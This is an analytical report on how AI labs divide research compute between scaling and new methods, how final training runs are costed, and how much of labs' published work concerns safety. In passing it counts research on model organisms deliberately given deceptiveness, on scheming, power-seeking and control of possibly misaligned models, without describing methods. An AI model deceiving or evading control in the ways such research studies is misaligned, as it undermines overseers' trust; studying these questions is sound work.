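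This is good evidence that scaling and research depend on each other. At about 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law gave over the same period. Researchers with small computers would have seen a useful improvement but could easily have missed how important it was. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may look worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. That strengthens Patel's objection to Sutskever, that researchers with a few dozen chips can invent the next transformer but may not be able to recognise it. Chinchilla's rule is also a clear case of research within scaling, since finding it took hundreds of training runs.

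The same figures also partly support the critics. If a single change of architecture was worth far more than years of refinements, a lab that only refines its existing design may be missing most of the possible gain. Gundlach and colleagues likewise suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

The factor of 352 is very uncertain, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters. Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the conclusion involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". But he is no more confident in the older figure, and accepts that progress may have been up to nine times slower than that work implied. His best guess for all improvements in training software, including data, is now about tenfold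 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

### Better data

Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, and says Beren Millidge makes the best argument for this. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up model size and data. He says even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because of data, since it only started to work once language models were good enough to get some answers right by themselves.

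In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times more efficient, while replacing the recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient.

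This is compatible with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues, who give most of the credit to architecture, because Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. Both studies find that refinements to the transformer since then have improved efficiency only a few times over, at least at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and judged from other people's work that it had improved efficiency at most threefold.

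Improving training data involves both scaling, such as downloading more of the internet, and research, such as inventing a filter that predicts which pages will improve a model. This makes it hard to place on either side of the argument about crowding out. Bigger models may gain less from careful filtering, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable. As training runs grow, the updates to a network can become unstable, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow. Much of the research on models has gone into solving these problems. A comparison of small models shows almost none of the benefit of that work, because small models rarely have these problems. This is probably the best reason to say that scaling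 contains research, because labs couldn't have built today's models just by buying more chips and using old methods.

### The gains of 2025 and 2026

Doubts about scaling grew in February 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls. Progress since then has been fast. In March 2025, Forethought wrote that AI systems had not yet surpassed human experts on AI research coding tasks lasting eight hours. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, though they still did poorly on complex debugging. In mathematics, models won olympiad medals in 2025 and solved open research problems in 2026.

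The labs' overall approach has clearly worked, but it is much harder to say which part deserves the credit. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Supporters of scaling and supporters of other research can both claim those gains, since reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new method that OpenAI then scaled.

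It is hard to separate the effects of scaling and new methods statistically, because compute has grown while methods have improved. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year. Suppose that compute also grows fourfold a year, that each fourfold increase adds *a* points to a benchmark score, and that each year of new methods adds *b* points. If the score rises by 10 points a year, we learn only that *a* + *b* = 10. The data fit equally well whether scaling contributed all of the gain, half of it, or none.

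Comparing labs whose compute grew at different rates would help, but outsiders rarely know how much compute a recent model took. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the training compute of models released since 2024. Even with those figures, progress may not divide into fixed shares for compute and ideas. If the transformer was worth a factor of 8 on a small computer and several hundred on a large one, most of its value came from combining the idea with more computing power.

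## Where research compute and money go

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the best estimates are indirect. Researchers at Epoch AI take a company's total spending on research compute and subtract the cost of the final training runs for its released models. The remainder is what the company spent on all other uses of its research compute.

### Pricing a final training run

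The totals come from leaked or official accounts, but the cost of the final runs usually has to be worked out. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it were never idle. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose a run takes 2 × 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, one chip at 25% utilisation does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs about 22 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $45 million.

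Denain and Wu are uncertain about the inputs, so they assume a range of 15% to 35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price. A run costs nearly five times as much with the most expensive combination as with the cheapest. They drew random values for these inputs 50,000 times to see how much the totals varied. In each draw they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, because they think both depend mostly on market conditions. This is cautious because it keeps errors in different models from cancelling out.

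Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run from the chips used, because it knew more about those than about the number of operations. It multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 90 to 165 days and by the same range of prices. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give a cost of about $390 million, so this run probably accounts for most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

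Companies pay for research some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compare each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | Models released | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
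| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies. They had to disclose their research compute when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

### How far to trust the estimates

OpenAI's total comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which later reached the press, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts, so a $1 billion charge in 2024 implies that OpenAI spent more than that on research compute. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which puts the research cost at $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to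 get a total of $5 billion.

The guess about amortisation makes little difference. With a four-year period, OpenAI's research compute would come to $7 billion and final runs would take about 7% of it. With no amortisation, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is a larger source of error. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the price were all at the top of their ranges, that model alone would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24% of $5 billion, but final runs would still have taken far less than half.

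The MiniMax figure is the least certain. Much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the final runs' share from 22.6% to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The period covered is also unclear. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives almost the same amount of research compute, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that period is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, and the final runs' share was below 22.6%.

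Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside providers, not the machines it runs itself, so its true share is probably also lower. An error in the other direction could come from chip utilisation in reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu put at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost of the reinforcement learning part of a run.

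These are all shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of operations, because experiments leave more chips idle. If OpenAI's other research used its chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, the final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the operations.

None of these problems changes the finding that final runs take a minority of research compute. The differences between companies are harder to interpret. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

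### What the other 90% could be

The estimates don't show how much research compute goes to scaling, because they group scaling experiments with synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research in the remaining 90.4% at OpenAI.

Some of this work only prepares for larger runs. Before a company commits hundreds of millions of dollars to one training run, it does smaller "derisking" runs to check that its settings will work. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on "how to turn compute into smarter models", as its leader Ted Moskovitz puts it in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, and tries to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute. Its experiments would count as part of the remainder in Denain and Wu's method, even though their purpose is to scale. The remainder might also include scaled-up runs whose models were disappointing and never released.

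We can at least put bounds on the answer. Count OpenAI's final runs entirely as scaling, and let *p* be the fraction of the remainder that prepared for scaling. Then:

scaling's share of research compute = 9.6% + *p* × 90.4%

| Fraction of the remainder that prepared for scaling | Scaling's share of research compute |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| A quarter | 32% |
| Half | 55% |
| Three quarters | 77% |
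| All | 100% |

Scaling took most of OpenAI's research compute if *p* was above about 45%. Outsiders have no good estimate of *p*, so the data could fit a lab that mostly scales or one that uses two thirds of its research compute for other things. Counting the final runs as pure scaling is also debatable, since labs first use many of their new methods at full size in those runs.

Developing new methods takes a fair amount of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations it took to develop each one. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, so if it had given a constant share of its compute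 to projects like these, the number it could run would have roughly doubled each year. But someone who shares LeCun's doubts about language models might not count these pre-training improvements as new ideas at all.

A large lab can spend a small part of its budget on new ideas and still outspend a company that does nothing else. OpenAI's remainder in 2024 was about $4.5 billion. If only a tenth of it had gone to untried ideas, that would have been about $450 million in one year, compared with the $3 billion that Sutskever's company has raised in its lifetime.

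### A smaller share of a larger budget

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and half for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research had taken about 74%. OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At those shares, its spending on research compute still grew by around 60%, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion.

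The final training run of OpenAI's main model shrank during that period. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training for most language models. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training so effective that a lab could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

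Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less. The new methods took many experiments to get right, and OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In Epoch AI's explanation, OpenAI was scaling up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, because competition from other labs left it too little time to do the same on a model as large as GPT-4.5. If so, the smaller final run doesn't mean that OpenAI had lost interest in scaling.

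Epoch AI expected final runs to grow. By one estimate, labs were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Tripling post-training took little extra compute while it was a tiny part of a run, but at that rate it would soon take nearly as much as tripling the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

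The move towards inference may also have been temporary. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel (2026), founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, discussed a shift of compute from inference back to research. The reason given is that labs are getting closer to AI that can improve itself, which would make research compute more valuable.

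Total budgets are growing so fast that spending on research compute can rise even as its share falls. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that goes to research, OpenAI will spend five times as much on research compute as it did in 2024, though research will have a smaller share of the total.

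### What company accounts leave out

Salaries and other costs come into view when the whole company is the total, as in Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
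| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |

Research compute is the largest spending item at all three companies. At MiniMax and Z.ai, it costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the entire staff, including non-researchers. It is therefore unlikely that either company is short of compute only because it spends too much on researchers, but these figures don't show what the researchers use the compute for.

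The Anthropic column is less reliable than the other two. Its figures come from press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the cost of inference from a reported profit margin. If the figures are right, research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending that year, a somewhat larger share than at OpenAI.

Google and Meta are harder to study because their AI labs share chips with the rest of each company. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Gemini models for corporate customers. Google DeepMind shares the rest with internal products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Outsiders can't check Hassabis's claim that half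 of his lab's effort goes to innovation when the total is this uncertain.

Anthropic has since published official accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion that made headlines is a poor guide to spending, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments.

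Anthropic also had research and development expenses of $9.74 billion in those six months, according to a chart in the trade magazine *R&D World*, published beside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. This figure overlaps with the compute bill, so adding the two would count some spending twice. Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of the compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

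Research and development cost more than the entire compute bill, so at least $0.8 billion of the research spending must have gone on something else, presumably mostly on people. If two thirds of the compute bill was for research, research compute came to about $6 billion and other research costs to about $3.8 billion. A two-thirds share would be slightly above the 60% that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025. This fits Patel's description of a shift towards research, but the gap is small and the two estimates come from different kinds of accounts.

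The headings "compute and infrastructure" and "research and development" don't separate final training runs from experiments, scaling from new methods, or safety research from capability research. The costs of trying a new architecture and of tuning the next large run would both fall under these same two headings.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many chips a lab has. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Part of the increase therefore reflects higher prices, and the supply of chips for Anthropic's researchers and customers grew less than the bill did.

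Future spending commitments are even less informative about research. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The company warns that its customers mostly pay by use, while its own contracts run for years. If demand is lower than it expects, it will be paying for chips that customers don't need, and research would be an obvious use for them. If demand is higher, researchers may have to give up chips to paying customers. The contracts don't fix how computing power will be divided between research and customers, and Anthropic itself may not know.

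### What a disclosure would have to contain

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how it allocates compute, including the share that went to safety during one week in July 2026. A disclosure would need to divide research compute more finely and cover a much longer period to show how much of a lab's research goes to scaling.

The share of compute that goes to final training runs depends heavily on the period measured, because final runs are bunched together. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run lasted from about May to September 2024. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily that year, it had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 H100 chips in the middle of the year, and the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of them. During a week in July, that run would have used between a fifth and a half of all OpenAI's compute, including what it used for customers. During a week in November, final runs might have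 used almost none. Over the whole year, they took about 7% of OpenAI's spending on compute.

The disclosure would also have to separate final runs from other research, and then divide the other research by purpose. One workable rule is to count an experiment as preparation for scaling if its success would lead the lab to train a larger model in much the same way, and as a search for something new if its success would lead the lab to change the method. Many experiments would fit both descriptions, and a lab should report those separately. If 40% of research compute was clearly for scaling, 35% was clearly for new methods and 25% was mixed, readers would know that scaling's share was between 40% and 65%, a much narrower range than the 9.6% to 100% that the OpenAI estimates allow.

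Labs would need a rule for classifying the inference their own staff use. A coding agent that writes an experiment is helping with research, but an accountant could reasonably count the chips it runs on as inference. As researchers hand more of their work to agents, a lab that counts this way would seem to be cutting its research compute even if it was doing more research. Reporting computing operations as well as dollars would also help, because chips sit idle and prices change.

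To test Sutskever's complaint about variety, outsiders would also need at least a list of the separate projects at several labs, with a short description of each. Labs have a good reason to withhold this, since even a one-line description might show competitors where a lab expects the next improvement to come from.

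## What the labs' publications show and what they hide

Labs keep their lists of projects private, but they publish papers and blog posts. Several researchers have counted these to estimate how much of the labs' research is about safety.

### Safety's share of what labs publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind index only to 2023. Finke used a Gemini language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

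Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. This surprised Finke, who had described a common belief that Anthropic devotes the most to safety. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are too thin for that conclusion. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, and Finke's collection seems to have missed the posts that appear only there. There are at least a dozen, including the results of Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's models. Several date from 2025, so leaving them out would lower Anthropic's share most at the end of the period, where a downward trend would show. Finke also suggests a harmless explanation, that Anthropic now writes more about products such as its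 coding agent while its safety research continues as before.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year. If half of the posts in a typical year were about safety, chance alone would move that year's share by around 20 percentage points. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, the figure is 12 points. Fitting a curve helps by pooling neighbouring years, but the confidence intervals for the three companies still overlap or nearly overlap. The rounding also loses information. Ten titles that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would count as no safety posts, though we would expect about four.

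Finke thinks the count's biggest fault is that it treats every item as equal. An entry in DeepMind's index is much less significant than a post on OpenAI's website. Finke therefore thinks DeepMind's figure is the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time that goes to safety. But DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models and reveals nothing useful to competitors. Those papers lower its safety share, even if its language-model researchers spend as much time on safety as those at other labs.

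*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger count to compare companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, the researchers judged 1,178 of the papers to be about safety and reliability. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

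The companies' figure mostly reflects Google's papers. Google and DeepMind together account for 969 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. Either of those two could have a very different share without changing the average much.

Strauss and colleagues define safety research broadly, including privacy, bias and the reliability of products already in use as well as the risks from misaligned models that many people mean by AI safety. They found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and had largely left ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with risky areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A lab could therefore publish plenty of safety research but little about how its products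 affect the people who use them.

Papers also vary widely in importance. In the same data, OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Microsoft's 32. *List of AI safety papers from companies* was going to include scores from safety researchers for each paper, so that the labs could be compared on quality as well as quantity, but its compiler dropped the plan because scorers would be hard to find.

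### The labs' part in a growing field

Safety research has grown quickly at the main academic conferences. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted them by title and abstract into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
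|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with safety's share rising from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva's classifier also worked from titles and abstracts, so the two counts may share some errors, but the rise doesn't depend on the choice of conferences. Both counts put discrimination and similar harms in a separate ethics class, which is one reason their shares are much lower than the 12% to 16% that Strauss and colleagues found.

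Most of this growth came from elsewhere, so it is of little use for judging the labs. The 2026 count also included a search of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, labs and funders. Such links appeared in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. These organisations were publishing far more than before, but the output of researchers with no connection to them had grown even faster.

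The labs' contribution to the safety papers looks quite different depending on how credit is assigned. Google DeepMind led 42 of them, slightly fewer than the Canadian institute Mila (46) and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (48). But 107 of the papers have at least one DeepMind author, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

The gap arises because lab researchers often help with papers that other people lead. For example, a DeepMind researcher might mentor a MATS fellow and co-author the resulting paper. That paper is one of DeepMind's 107, but it counts as a MATS paper when only the leading organisation gets credit. The rules for deciding who led a paper were also looser for non-corporate organisations, so some papers credited to Mila may have involved Mila only through a mentor.

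Neither number measures effort well. Counting only the papers that DeepMind led leaves out the time its staff spend on other people's projects, while counting every paper with a DeepMind author gives it full credit for work in which one employee may have played a small part. Even on the more generous count, the three labs' papers total 232, with any joint papers counted more than once, or about a tenth of all the safety papers at these conferences. However, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of worldwide safety research, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the institutions that produce the most safety articles.

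Conference papers are only part of what the labs release. A lab can post a result on its blog within a week instead of waiting months for peer review, and much safety research appears only in blog posts, preprints and workshop papers.

### Which safety research the labs choose

A lab's choice of safety topics gives some evidence of its motives. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there, and sorted the papers by hand. They then considered how each company could benefit from each kind of research, through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or more useful products, and used this to predict which kinds the companies would do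 more of.

| Kind of safety research | Papers | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | stays common |
| Interpretability: explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | stays common |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | stays common |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | stays common |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 | some growth |
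| Honesty of models | 3 | some growth |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 | some growth |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | little growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | little growth |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | little growth |

The largest category of safety papers, training on human feedback, was also the most profitable. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes models far more helpful to customers. Counting it as capability research would cut the labs' safety papers from 80 to 49. Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, since customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its history and values might explain this better than its business incentives.

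Two years later, some of the predicted gaps remain. "Model organisms" are simple models that researchers give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety training removes it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid this research because it might alarm the public, invite regulation or create legal liability, though they thought Anthropic might continue it anyway. Anthropic has done so, and its alignment blog includes several such studies. They are still rare at conferences, where the 2026 count found only 5 among 2,328 safety papers. The true number is probably higher, since each paper received a single label and some may have been counted under "scheming and deception", a category with 34 papers.

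The sample included 45 papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, or about 2%. This is still a small share for a subject that becomes more important as companies deploy large teams of agents. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had weak incentives to do this research because it is hard to say which company is to blame when two companies' systems cause an accident together. DeepMind was already doing more of it than the table shows. The sample missed some of its papers on cooperation between agents because their titles lacked the search terms or their first authors worked elsewhere.

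"Safety by design" means building AI on different principles that make it easier to prove safe. The 2026 count has no category for it. The closest is agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency, with 27 papers. There is little sign that the labs have taken up the wider idea, which would mean moving away from deep learning and giving up the methods their products depend on. Research on control was expected to grow at the labs if outsiders showed that it worked. It had only 9 conference papers by 2026, but that number is a poor test of the prediction because much of this research is published outside conferences.

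One commenter in the online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* guessed that researchers outside the labs had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone, and argued that counting papers was a poor way to compare them with the labs. The objection has some merit, because a gap in the labs' publications may matter little if universities are filling it, unless the research requires access to the largest models.

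### No count of scaling

No study appears to have separated scaling from other capability research in the labs' publications. Finke's classifier had one label for capabilities, the 2026 conference count had a single class for both, and Strauss and colleagues divided only the safety papers into topics. Barnett's catalogue of pre-training improvements comes closest, but it doesn't classify a lab's whole output.

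It would be hard to learn much from adding a scaling label to one of these classifiers, though adding it would be easy. A paper that fits a scaling law to a new architecture belongs under both scaling and other research. A title and abstract may also reveal little about how the lab intends to use the work. And labs are most likely to keep quiet about the work they will use in their next model. Suppose a lab tries ten new architectures, finds that one works at large scale, publishes the nine that didn't and uses the tenth in its next model. Someone reading its papers would see many new architectures and conclude that none of them worked at large scale.

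### How withholding changes the share

Publications can also misrepresent how labs divide their research between safety and capabilities. A better training method can help a competitor within months, so a lab has a good reason to keep it secret. A safety result usually reveals less that competitors can use, and publishing it can improve the lab's reputation and help it recruit. Labs therefore probably publish a larger fraction of their safety research than of their capability research.

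Counting papers can give a very misleading picture of a lab's research if the lab publishes some kinds of work more often than others. A lab might have 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capability projects, it produces 8 safety papers and 9 capability papers. Someone who counts the papers would conclude that safety makes up 47% (8 of 17) of the lab's research, when the true share is 10%.

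The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the ratio of safety to capability projects:

published odds = true odds × (safety publication rate / capability publication rate)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the lab is eight times as likely to publish a safety project, so the published odds are 8 to 9. To work back from the papers to the projects, a reader needs to know how much more readily the lab publishes safety research. For a published share of 47%, the answer ranges widely:

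| Safety publication rate divided by capability publication rate | True safety share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 16 | 5% |

Outsiders don't know how any lab divides its research effort between scaling compute and other research. A lab's own figures for the share of its compute that goes to safety can serve only as a rough check, since some safety work needs few chips.

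A small difference in publication rates would reverse the comparison between companies and universities. If universities publish safety and capability research equally readily, but companies are 1.4 times as likely to publish a safety project as a capability project, the companies' 16% corresponds to a true safety share of about 12%, the same as the universities'. If companies are twice as likely to publish a safety project, their true share is under 9%. It would be surprising if the ratio at the large labs were below 1.4, so these data don't show that companies put more of their research into safety than universities do.

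Trends have the same weakness. If the imaginary lab started publishing only 5% of its capability projects, safety's share of its publications would rise from 47% to 64% with no change in its research. OpenAI's rising safety share in Finke's data could be due to more safety research, less openness about capabilities, or both. Likewise, a lab that starts publishing more about its products can appear to be losing interest in safety.

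Labs also withhold some safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that details of how a lab defends its models against attack could help attackers, so robustness research is probably more common inside the labs than in their publications. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a lab the usual commercial reason to keep them secret. Other research goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing it up. If the imaginary lab published only 40% of its safety projects, and still published 10% of its capability projects, safety would make up 31% of its published work, which is still three times its true share.

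### Tighter rules on publishing

The best evidence that labs have become more secretive is an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Some papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

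One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with most of a decade's gains in language model efficiency. If a lab made a discovery of that size today, outsiders might learn of it only from the quality of the lab's next model.

The restrictions also covered work outside capability research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that the Financial Times also heard DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Research on a model's weaknesses is often safety research. Finke reports that acquaintances on DeepMind's safety teams say they have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish than colleagues at other labs. This is hearsay,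 but it suggests that safety's share of DeepMind's publications may overstate its safety work less than the imaginary lab's did.

DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they can publish, which saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us that summarizes the report. Both sides could be right, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers about biology, weather and older methods while keeping its most valuable results on language models to itself.

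Strauss and colleagues found some supporting evidence in their own counts. Between 2023 and 2024, publications on generative AI fell somewhat across the institutions they studied, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be deliberately holding papers back, but also that it has changed from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini models. Researchers who work on a product have less time to write papers, regardless of the lab's publication rules.

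Evidence about industry as a whole is mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with an industry author had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Industry papers tended to document their code and data better than academic ones. One possible reason is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020.

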